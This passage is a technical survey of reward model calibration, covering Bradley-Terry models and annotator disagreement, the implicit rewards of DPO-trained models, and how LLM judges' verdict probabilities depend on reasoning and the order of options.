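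People disagree more about some pairs of answers than others, so a single correction to the scale of the gaps isn't enough to account for disagreement. Reward models are also bad at identifying the pairs that divide people. Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models gave similar gaps to pairs on which annotators were divided and pairs on which they agreed, even when the models were trained on every individual vote. Training on all the votes made the models less confident overall, but not specifically on the pairs that divided annotators.

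Ties were a partial exception. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, the model trained on majority votes gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 0.66, compared with 0.79 where annotators agreed on a winner. For Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a much larger public model, the figures were 0.76 and 0.84. These averages are bound to be above 0.5 because they always use the higher-scored answer, but 0.76 is still high for ties.

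Most disagreements between annotators come from differences in taste, so a larger pool of annotators would measure a split more precisely but would not remove it.

### Training on more than the winner

The most direct remedy is to train on the share of votes instead of a single winner. If z is the share of annotators who prefer A, the loss becomes

−z log σ(g) − (1 − z) log σ(−g),

which is lowest at g = ln(z / (1 − z)). This requires several votes per pair, which are expensive. Liu and colleagues propose to get similar information from one annotator by offering graded options, known as ordinal feedback. They would tell annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer, and use z = 0.75 for that label, which corresponds to a gap of 1.10.

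In the simulation, finer labels improved accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 77% with two label options to 80% with three, 81% with five, and 82% with exact probabilities. The Gemma model's accuracy rose from 82% with two options to 86% with three or five, and 87% with exact probabilities.

The method relies on the labels being right on average, meaning that the mean of z equals the true share of people who prefer A. In the simulation this was true by construction. With human annotators it is doubtful, because how strongly one person prefers an answer is not the same as how many people prefer it. If A and B are identical except that B has a typo, nearly everyone will find A slightly better. The correct z is then close to 1, but the "slightly better" label would set it to 0.75. Liu and colleagues instruct annotators to estimate other people's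 opinions, but it is unclear how well annotators can do this.

Wang and colleagues used strength of preference differently. Their labels have a strength m of 1 (slightly better), 2 (better) or 3 (much better), and they compared three losses on the same data with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the base model:

| Loss | Formula | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | −log σ(gap) | 91.5% |
| Margin | −log σ(gap − m) | 91.5% |
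| Scaled | −m log σ(gap) | 92.7% |

Neither the margin loss nor the scaled loss makes σ(gap) a better preference probability, and both can make it worse, although the scaled loss ranked answers best. The margin loss treats a gap of 3 on a "much better" pair like a gap of 0, so it widens gaps on the pairs where they are already wide. The scaled loss counts a "much better" label three times. For example, if seven labels on similar pairs say that the first answer is slightly better and three say that the second is much better, the weighted count is 7 to 9 and the best gap is ln(7/9) = −0.25. The model would then score the second answer higher, although 70% of the labels went to the first. This may be a sensible way to weigh people's interests, but σ(gap) would no longer estimate the share of people who prefer each answer.

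Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, compute a margin from the reward model itself instead of collecting labels for preference strength. The reward model can still generate text, and the margin M measures how much more easily it predicts the chosen answer than the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(gap − M), plus a term that preserves the model's ability to write. For role-playing chatbots, where annotation is especially subjective, Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over an ordinary Bradley-Terry model in ranking answers. They did not test calibration. Training fits σ(gap − M) to the labels, so applying σ to the gap alone gives the wrong number. Because M comes from the model's own confidence, it adds no information about how divided people are.

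### Ensembles that reproduce the split

Halpern and colleagues use several reward models, rather than a single score, to represent the distribution of opinion. Each model has a weight, which counts toward the answer it scores higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the models that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. Such an ensemble can represent the circular preferences described above, with one model for each of the three rankings.

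They build the ensemble one model at a time, fitting the first to the vote shares and each later one to the remaining error, then adjusting the weights. They did this on four datasets, using eight models based on Llama-3-8B for each. Three of the datasets contain human votes, and the fourth, PersonalLLM, uses scores from other models instead. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models usually had a lower squared error than is possible for any single model that puts all its weight on one answer. Adding models beyond about the sixth brought little further gain.

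This comparison favors ensembles more than it may seem to. When 70% of annotators prefer A, a single all-or-nothing vote has a squared error of at least 0.3² = 0.09, but a single Bradley-Terry model with a gap of 0.85 would give a probability of 0.7 and have no error. The experiment therefore shows that a few votes are better than one, but not whether an ensemble is better than one model with well-fitted gaps.

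Halpern and colleagues also prove that a small ensemble can be accurate in principle. If each model copies the preferences of one of k randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error is at most 1/(4k), so some ensemble of 25 models has a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1. However, finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, under standard assumptions, even when the true vote shares are known.

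Zhang and colleagues tried a more efficient approach, in which a single model predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer, with a spread that reflects how much annotators differ. Its AUROC for distinguishing pairs of answers that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on was 0.16 higher than that of standard reward models.

### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that most of this is unnecessary for improving a language model's answers. They focus on order consistency, meaning that the reward model ranks answers as the true reward would. They see little reason to get the probabilities right as well, which is potentially a harder problem. As an alternative to Bradley-Terry, they train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a single answer was chosen or rejected, and use its output before the sigmoid as the score.

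They are right about best-of-N, picking the better of two answers, keeping the best few answers to each prompt, and measuring accuracy on pairs.

The argument does not extend to one common use of the scores, which is training a policy to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Halpern and colleagues write out the ideal policy under this objective. It gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times e^(r/β), where r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model finds three answers equally likely, and β = 1. If they score 0, 1 and 2, the policy gives the best one a probability of 0.67. If they score 0, 1 and 10, it gives the best one more than 0.999. The order is the same in both cases, but the second policy almost never produces the other two answers.

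Order consistency also assumes that the answers have a true order. Sun and colleagues model disagreement as annotators' difficulty in telling apart answers of similar value. This model fits a pair of proofs when one contains a subtle mistake. It fits less well when half the annotators want a short reply and half want a long one, which is a common kind of disagreement according to Zhang and colleagues' analysis. A single score can still rank the majority's favourite highest, but best-of-N will then return that answer every time, even if only 51% of annotators prefer it.

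### Why calibrated gaps look underconfident on benchmarks

Benchmark designers usually want pairs in which one answer is clearly better. Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench from pairs in which one answer is better for a verifiable reason, and they expect a good reward model to choose that answer 100% of the time. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that top models score above 95% on RewardBench, which is why the benchmark no longer separates them.

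Suppose a reward model is trained on crowdworkers' choices, and it learns that the higher-scoring answer wins 70% of the time at its typical score gap. It then gives that answer a probability of 0.7 in each of 100 benchmark pairs. If the higher-scoring answer is the verified one in 95 of them, the probability is 0.25 too low and the model looks badly underconfident. The same model could still be perfectly calibrated on a random sample of its training pairs, because the benchmark leaves out pairs that divided people and measures how often the verified answer wins instead of how many people prefer it.

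A model that could recognise clear pairs would avoid part of this error by giving them wider gaps. Experts seem to agree on such pairs. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), three senior doctoral students in computer science judged 50 RewardBench pairs that the best models most often got wrong, and their majority vote matched the benchmark's label 98% of the time. If every annotator had the same chance of being right on every pair, that chance would be about 92%, so a model calibrated to these experts should assign the correct answer a probability of about 0.92. Crowdworkers might disagree more about the same pairs, because a bug in a program is easy to miss.

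The opposite mistake, a probability that is too high, is harder to notice. Training on a single label per pair can widen a reward model's score gaps until they imply a probability of 0.95 for almost every pair. The model will then look perfectly calibrated on a benchmark where it is right 95% of the time, but on ordinary requests, where perhaps 65% of people prefer the answer it scores higher, the implied probability will be too high by 0.3.

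## What does the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model measure?

The implicit reward of an answer measures how much DPO training raised or lowered the probability that the language model gives to that answer. As with a classifier's score gap, applying σ to the difference between two implicit rewards gives an estimate of how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other. The estimate depends on using the right reference model and scaling constant, β. Several studies measure how often the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward, but there appears to be no published measurement of how well calibrated the estimated probabilities are.

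### From the training objective to the score

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual RLHF objective, reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. For a prompt x, the policy π should maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over the answers y that the policy writes and π_ref is the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the same answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and β sets how much that costs.

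Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF, solves this line by line. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a quantity to minimise:

E[log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)) )].

The policy should therefore match the denominator as closely as it can. But the denominator's values, added up over all possible answers, do not come to 1, so they are not probabilities. Dividing each of them by their sum fixes this:

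Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β).

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and the rescaled distribution, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

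The first term is the implicit reward. It is positive if the policy gives the answer a higher probability than the reference model does. The second term is the same for every answer to a prompt, and nobody can compute it in practice because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the problem by putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, which needs only the gap between two answers to the same prompt. Both answers have the same β log Z(x), so it cancels, and the training loss becomes

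loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_chosen|x) / π_ref(y_chosen|x)] − β log[π(y_rejected|x) / π_ref(y_rejected|x)]).

In the earlier example with three equally likely answers, β = 1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the implicit rewards under the best policy are −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69. Each is lower than the original reward by log Z(x) = 1.31, so the gaps between answers are unchanged.

The formula also gives a number for models that were never trained on preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that a policy is always the best policy for its own implicit reward, provided that it assigns zero probability to any answer to which the reference model assigns zero probability. The log ratio of two unrelated chatbots would therefore also count as a "reward", and only training on preference pairs connects the number to what people prefer.

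### Scores for different prompts are not comparable

The zero point of a Bradley-Terry classifier is arbitrary, whereas an implicit reward is zero when the policy and the reference model give an answer the same probability. Equal probabilities are only weak evidence of how good the answer is.

Suppose β = 1, every correct answer has a true reward of 5, and every wrong answer has a true reward of 0. Before training, the reference model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 0.1% of the time.

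| Question | Correct before training | Correct under the best policy | Implicit reward if correct | Implicit reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 99.9% | 0.10 | −4.90 |
| Hard | 0.1% | 13% | 4.86 | −0.14 |

The gap between a correct and a wrong answer is 5 for both questions, as it should be. But the correct answer to the easy question scores only 0.10, because its probability had almost no room to rise. A wrong answer to the hard question scores −0.14, which is only slightly lower.

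The sign of an implicit reward is no more informative. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, so log ratios of −5 and −20 give the same loss as +10 and −5. Lambert points out that training can therefore lower the probability of the chosen answer, as long as it lowers that of the rejected answer more. *From r to Q* (2024) reports that when DPO followed fine-tuning on example answers, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected answers fell during DPO training while the gap between them grew. Without that earlier fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of chosen answers stayed above zero.

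### Longer answers can have larger scores

The probability that a language model gives an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The log ratio of the whole answer is therefore a sum over tokens, as *RMGAP* (2026) writes it, and a longer answer has more terms. If β = 0.1 and the log ratio of answer A exceeds that of answer B by 0.05 per token, two 100-token answers have a reward gap of 0.5 and a preference probability of 0.62. Two 1,000-token answers have a gap of 5 and a probability of 0.993, although people may not agree any more about long answers than about short ones.

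In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 answers to each prompt from a DPO-trained model. The answer with the highest implicit reward was on average 1,031 characters longer than the one with the lowest. Chen and colleagues attribute this to annotators' preference for long answers, but UltraFeedback, the preference dataset behind their models, had almost no such bias. Part of the cause may be that when a policy scores its own answers, each further token adds a KL divergence, which is never negative, to the expected log ratio. Long answers would then tend to score higher even if the labels were unbiased.

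Chen and colleagues corrected the bias by subtracting 0.023 from the score for each character, which changed the average length difference from 1,031 characters to −21. They then used the scores to train the model further. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as decided by an automatic judge, was 18.9% with the correction and 13.3% without it. Doubling the correction made the answers much shorter and reduced the win rate to 14.4%. Such a penalty has to suit the scale of the scores. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) found that a simple length penalty had no effect on most DPO-trained models because their log ratios were so large.

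### The probability depends on β

If answer A has a log ratio of +12 and answer B has one of −3, the difference is 15 and the score gap is 15β.

| β | Score gap | Probability that a rater prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.9999997 |

A ranks above B in every row, so β isn't needed for ranking. *RMGAP* and *RewardBench* (Lambert and colleagues) both compare log ratios without β. Applying σ to those raw log ratios would be equivalent to setting β = 1 and would make nearly every preference look certain.

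The difference in log ratios gives the right reward gap only when multiplied by the β used in training, because training fits σ(β × difference in log ratios) to the labels. If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 0.85. The log ratios must then differ by 8.5 if β is 0.1, and by 85 if β is 0.01. Multiplying by the training β gives 0.85 in both cases.

Even computing the implicit reward with the β used in training does not guarantee a good probability. Training on only one label per comparison can widen the gaps between rewards, as it does between classifier scores, and training can also stop before the log ratios have moved far enough.

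### The reference model matters too

Developers do not always publish the reference model. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a common workaround of setting π_ref to 1 for every answer, so that the score depends only on the policy. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the log probabilities of A and B are −200 and −120 under the reference model, and −188 and −123 under the policy. Their log ratios are +12 and −3, as before, so A scores higher. Without the reference model, the scores depend only on −188 and −123, so B scores higher. At β = 0.1, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A falls from 0.82 to 0.0015. The score then mostly reflects how predictable the text is, which favours short answers and common phrasing.

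Using the wrong reference model causes a different error. If the reference is the pretrained model instead of the instruction-tuned model that DPO started from, the log ratio also includes everything instruction tuning changed. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* reports noisier results for DPO-trained models partly because some of their reference models were unavailable.

The reference model is not always necessary for ranking. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained implicit rewards for judging steps in a solution, and found no loss in performance when it left the reference model out of both training and scoring, so the scores had been fitted without one. The test measured how well the scores selected answers, which does not require a correct probability.

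### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

DPO-trained models and classifiers can learn from the same pairs with the same loss, but they do not perform equally well on new data. Lin, Seto and colleagues trained both kinds on three preference datasets, using three base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters (*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, 2024). They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets.

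On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the implicit reward and the classifier were about equally accurate, with the classifier ahead in 52% of the comparisons. On the other datasets, the classifier was ahead in more than 90%. The implicit rewards were less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. Sometimes the order reversed. With Gemma-7B trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, the implicit reward was more accurate on familiar data (75.3% to 71.7%) but less accurate on unfamiliar data (66.3% to 68.3%). Lin and colleagues also tested changing only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the model that wrote the answers, and the classifier was more accurate in both tests.

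The gap is larger between some public models. In *RMGAP*, which tests reward models on diverse preferences, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO averaged 55%, while two Skywork classifiers also based on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 65% and 68%. The models were trained on different data, so the type of reward model may explain only part of the difference.

### Why implicit rewards generalise differently

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a DPO-trained model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. It therefore rejects the explanation that an implicit reward model has a harder job than a classifier because it must learn to do both. An implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference model, so a correct answer can score well and still be very unlikely. With β = 0.1, a gap of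 1 in the implicit reward requires a log ratio difference of 10, or a factor of about 22,000. If the reference model gives a correct answer a probability of one in a billion, an increase by that factor raises it to only about 1 in 45,000.

They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. An implicit reward model based on Pythia-1B distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, compared with 98.0% for a classifier. The same implicit reward model never produced a correct route when asked for one.

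Razin and colleagues instead argue that implicit rewards depend more on the exact words in an answer. Suppose training raises the probability of "Yes" as the first word of an answer. The probabilities of all possible first words must add up to 1, so some of the increase may come from "Certainly", and an answer that means the same thing then gets a lower score. A classifier scores an answer from the model's internal state after reading it, written h below. If only the classifier's head is trained, one training step on a pair changes the score of another answer in proportion to

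h_other · (h_chosen − h_rejected),

where the dot is an inner product, which is larger when the vectors point in similar directions. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar internal states, so their scores tend to rise together even if they share no words.

In a simplified setting with one-token answers and fixed internal states, Razin and colleagues prove that DPO training never changes the relative probability of two tokens missing from the training answers. The implicit reward model's accuracy on such pairs therefore stays at 50%, while a classifier can do better.

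In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers and implicit reward models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of model were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the classifiers were still perfect, but the implicit reward models chose the right answer only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the implicit reward models had learned to rank the new wordings the wrong way round.

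Razin and colleagues then trained six language models on general chat data (UltraFeedback) or mathematics (RewardMATH). They tested the models on similar data, on answers with the same kind of content but different wording, and on different subjects. The margin in the table is the average distance between the two scores in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of the model's scores.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy: classifier | Accuracy: implicit | Margin: classifier | Margin: implicit |
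|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar | 75% | 65% | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| Chat | Different wording | 67% | 60% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Chat | Different subject | 62% | 72% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Similar | 97% | 97% | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| Mathematics | Different wording | 99% | 52% | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| Mathematics | Different subject | 51% | 52% | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The implicit rewards did much worse on new wordings, as the explanation predicts, but they were 10 points ahead when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code. The claim that implicit rewards generalise worse is therefore too broad. Razin and colleagues leave the advantage on new subjects unexplained.

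The classifiers had wider margins in every row, which can help reinforcement learning because nearly equal scores give the policy little to learn from. The margins do not show which kind of reward model is better calibrated, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale that determines σ(gap), and the margin counts gaps in the wrong direction as well as the right one.

### The case for implicit rewards

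Anyone who has a DPO-trained model and its reference model can compute the implicit reward without further training. The reward can also help improve the DPO-trained model. Chen and colleagues used it to score a model's own answers, paired the best with the worst, and ran another round of DPO on these pairs, mixed with some of the original preference data. After two rounds, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for a model based on Mistral-7B, and from 18.2% to 27.6% for one based on Llama-3-8B. The gains did not continue beyond three rounds.

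They also compared reward models on 500 pairs of answers written by the Mistral-based model. That model's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's preferences on 69.8% of pairs. A classifier trained from the same base model on the same data agreed on 62.4%, and another classifier trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6%. Implicit rewards may therefore be particularly good for ranking answers from their own policy.

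Lin and colleagues, by contrast, got better results with a classifier than with the implicit reward. They trained Gemma-2B for two further rounds on its own answers, labelled either by its implicit reward or by a classifier. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 11.1% with the implicit reward and to 13.9% with the classifier. The two studies used different base models and classifiers, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

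Developers can also use gaps in implicit reward to choose training data. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) treats the gap between two answers as a measure of how difficult the pair is.

### Calibration remains largely unmeasured

All of these comparisons concern which answer scores higher, not calibration. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) trained classifiers and DPO models on the same summaries in the same order. It plots a calibration curve for the classifiers but reports only accuracy for the implicit rewards, which were less accurate than the classifiers at all three model sizes.

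Several papers on DPO use the word "calibration" in other senses. Two of them are about a language model's confidence in its own answers, not whether a gap in implicit reward matches people's preferences. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that DPO made this confidence less reliable, while *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) modified DPO to make it more reliable. *Cal-DPO* (2024) comes closer by trying to match the implicit reward to a true reward, but it does not compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies.

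The missing measurement would be simple to make. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a few lines of code that apply σ to score gaps and check the results against the labels in ten bins. For implicit rewards, the gaps should include the training β. The two answers in each pair should also be in random order, because if the chosen answer always came first, the observed frequency would be 100% in every bin.

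Accuracy alone can show that the probabilities computed from the implicit reward are too high only when it is below 50%. The answer with the higher score always gets a probability of at least 0.5. In Razin and colleagues' test with paraphrases, that answer was correct only about 2% of the time, so the probabilities were too high by at least 0.48 on average, whatever the value of β. An accuracy of 65% doesn't show whether the probabilities are too high, because they could average 0.65 or 0.95.

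## Are the judgments of generative reward models better calibrated?

Generative reward models, or judges, are not reliably better calibrated than classifiers. Their main advantage is that a developer can ask them directly whether an answer is correct, while a classifier's score always refers to the event recorded in its training labels. But judges tend to be overconfident on hard questions, and their verdicts can change with the order of the options in the prompt.

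### Four ways to get a number

A judge that has to answer "yes" or "no" gives a probability to every token that could come next. A developer can add up the probabilities of the tokens that mean "yes", written q(yes), do the same for "no", and calculate

p(yes) = q(yes) / (q(yes) + q(no)).

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) calculates p(yes) by dividing q(yes) by the sum of q(yes) and q(no). If q(yes) is 0.6 and q(no) is 0.2, p(yes) is 0.75, and the remaining 0.2 is ignored. The result estimates how likely the model is to write "yes" instead of "no" at that point in the text. It equals the probability that the answer is correct only if training has made the two match.

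The formula also assumes that the verdict appears at the position where the developer reads it. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested judges that compare two answers. Three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. The researchers pooled 924 such pairs and still read a verdict from the first token. Swapping the order of the two answers changed which one that verdict favored on 89.7% of the pairs, compared with 47.5% when they let the judge finish writing. The first-token verdict mostly favored whichever answer came first. Using it changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

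A judge can also write down its confidence, such as "90% sure". The model generates this number like any other text, so it reflects what the model has learned to write in such places, which may be mostly habit. In *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), the median model stated a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions in one test and 93% in another. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model faced situations that called for uncertainty and wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words and 80% of the time when it had to pick a number. Neither study used judging tasks, but judges produce their written confidence in the same way. A written rating such as 8 out of 10 has the same problem, and it also does not refer to any event.

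A third method is to ask the judge the same question several times, with some randomness, and count how many verdicts agree. This estimates how often the judge would repeat its verdict, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time has 100% agreement. The result also depends on how much randomness the developer allows, and ten samples give only a rough figure.

The fourth method uses the probabilities of all the ratings a judge could give and takes their average. Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to its ratings of two answers:

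| Answer | Rating 6 | Rating 7 | Rating 8 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6.8 |

The two answers tie on their most likely rating, which is 7, but A has the higher mean rating. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o rated RewardBench answers without writing reasoning, the most likely ratings were tied on 17% of pairs, and the right answer had the higher mean in 72% of those ties.

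The mean estimates the judge's average rating, not a probability. An answer that is certain to get a 5 has the same mean as one that is equally likely to get a 1 or a 9. The full distributions give a kind of preference probability. If the judge drew one rating for each answer in the table, A would get the higher rating 45% of the time and B 13%, and they would tie 42% of the time. These figures describe the judge's ratings, and people's preferences may be quite different.

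### Reasoning before the verdict

Many judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, which can push the probability of the verdict word close to 0 or 1. If the reasoning ends with "A's proof is complete, while B divides by zero", the verdict will almost certainly be A, even if B never divides by zero.

Suppose a judge would write reasoning in favour of A 60% of the time and in favour of B 40% of the time, and that it then gives the favoured answer a probability of 0.99. Over all the reasoning it might write, the probability that it chooses A is

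0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598.

But a developer who reads the probability of the verdict word after one piece of reasoning sees either 0.99 or 0.01. Sampling many verdicts, each with its own reasoning, would recover the 0.6.

Wang and colleagues tested this by asking judges for a verdict either immediately or after a brief explanation. They measured the standard deviation of the judge's distribution over possible verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, a two-way verdict with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has a standard deviation of 0.10. The table gives the average standard deviations on RewardBench.

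| Judge | Task | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Rate one answer | 0.039 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4o | Choose between two | 0.002 | 0.065 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rate one answer | 0.060 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Choose between two | 0.215 | 0.318 |

The spread was smaller with reasoning in every comparison, including those on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human judgments.

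A narrower spread is justified if the reasoning makes the judge more accurate. When Llama-3.1-8B chose between two answers, reasoning raised its RewardBench accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2% and lowered its mean squared error from 0.214 to 0.187. But GPT-4o always had its lowest squared error on this task without reasoning. Judges that rated answers and used the mean rating were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons.

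These judges were older models that wrote only short explanations. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that models with switchable long reasoning were more accurate with it on. Giving the non-reasoning version seven worked examples used 4.5 times as much computation and gained less than half as much accuracy. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that on hard comparisons, weaker judges became much less consistent without reasoning, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly.

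Most of the newer evidence on confidence comes from models answering questions rather than judging answers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked frontier models to state their confidence on multiple-choice questions and found that more reasoning effort generally improved their calibration. But *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that reasoning models' written confidence was systematically too high. The errors in both written confidence and token probabilities were concentrated among high-confidence answers.

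Reasoning can also lead a judge to accept a wrong answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested judges with and without the reasoning behind each answer. On one set, where about 36% of the answers were correct, Qwen3-8B accepted 64% of the answers without the reasoning and 94% with it. This is indirect evidence about verdict words, because the judge was reading another model's reasoning. None of these experiments directly compared the verdict word's probability after sound and unsound reasoning by the judge itself.

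### A model trained to give a distribution over ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* introduces the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM), which rates an answer without writing out any reasoning. The prompt defines a scale from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 means bad, 4 to 6 normal and 7 to 9 good. OPRM rescales its next-token probabilities for the nine digits so that they add up to 1. The reward is the mean rating under these probabilities.

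The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on about 130,000 preference pairs. Training treats the two ratings in a pair as independent draws and maximises the probability that the chosen answer gets the higher one:

P(chosen rated higher) = Σ_s p_chosen(s) · P(rejected rated below s),

where s runs over the ratings from 1 to 9. In the earlier table, this probability is 0.45 if A is the chosen answer, because the formula counts ties as failures. Moving 0.1 of A's probability from rating 7 to rating 8 raises it to 0.51. Such a move towards a higher rating never lowers the result, so training pushes chosen answers towards 9 and rejected answers towards 1. As with the Bradley-Terry loss on single labels, the loss is lowest when the model is certain.

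A second version also uses labels that rate each answer as bad, normal or good. GPT-4o scored the answers on qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and the researchers converted its average scores into these three tiers. In mathematics and coding, they checked answers against the known solution and relabeled wrong ones as "bad".

For a good chosen answer and a normal rejected one, the simplest objective would be to maximise the probability that the first gets a 7, 8 or 9 and the second a 4, 5 or 6. But this objective wouldn't reward the model for giving the chosen answer a 9 rather than a 7. The researchers therefore use what they call region flooding, which widens the set of rating combinations that count as success so that the objective rewards moving the two ratings further apart.

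| Model (32 billion parameters) | Accuracy on tiers | ECE on tiers | Accuracy on RewardBench pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B before training | 69.6% | 26.7% | not reported |
| OPRM | 81.0% | 10.6% | 91.3% |
| OPRM with region flooding | 90.9% | 5.2% | 88.9% |

The ECE, also computed on RewardBench answers, compares the model's confidence with how often an answer belongs to the tier the model gives it, rather than how often the answer is preferred or correct. The researchers grouped the ratings into the three tiers and compared them with tier labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. The accuracies in the first column evidently refer to tiers too, since they differ from the accuracies on pairs.

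Part of the improvement from 10.6% to 5.2% arose because only the second version was trained on tier labels, and GPT-4o helped produce both those labels and the test labels. Still, a single rating from this model has a more definite meaning than a Bradley-Terry score. Experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad answers, and the region-flooding version's ratings shifted to between 7 and 9 for the good answers and between 1 and 3 for the bad ones.

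Better calibration on tiers did not consistently bring better accuracy on pairs. Region flooding lowered RewardBench accuracy at all four model sizes, by 0.2 to 2.4 points overall and by 6 to 12 points on the reasoning pairs, which cover mathematics and coding. It raised accuracy on PPE's correctness tests by 1 to 2 points. The researchers suggest that noisy tier labels caused the mixed results, but mathematics and coding are where they could check the labels against known solutions.

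### Sensitivity to the order of the options

A judge's verdict can depend on the order in which the prompt lists the options. Agnihotri and Kapoor built a judge on Qwen3.8-27B and read its verdict from the probabilities of the option letters. They normally asked every question in both orders and averaged the results. Without this averaging, the judge lost 5.4 percentage points of accuracy on PPE and 8.8 on RM-Bench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. On PPE the judge assessed one answer at a time, so the order of the options "correct" and "incorrect" changed some of its verdicts. A model that their company had trained to choose between options lost at most 0.8 points.

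Judges that compare two answers often reverse their verdict when the answers swap places. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the share of reversed verdicts ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A reversal is a useful sign that the first verdict may be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, where each pair contains a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. The judges' first verdicts were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where the verdict stayed the same after the swap, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it reversed, about as often as guessing.

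*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge with a small difference can still reverse its verdict often when the two answers are swapped. If it picks whichever answer comes first on a quarter of pairs and whichever comes second on another quarter, the two biases cancel out, but half its verdicts depend on the order.

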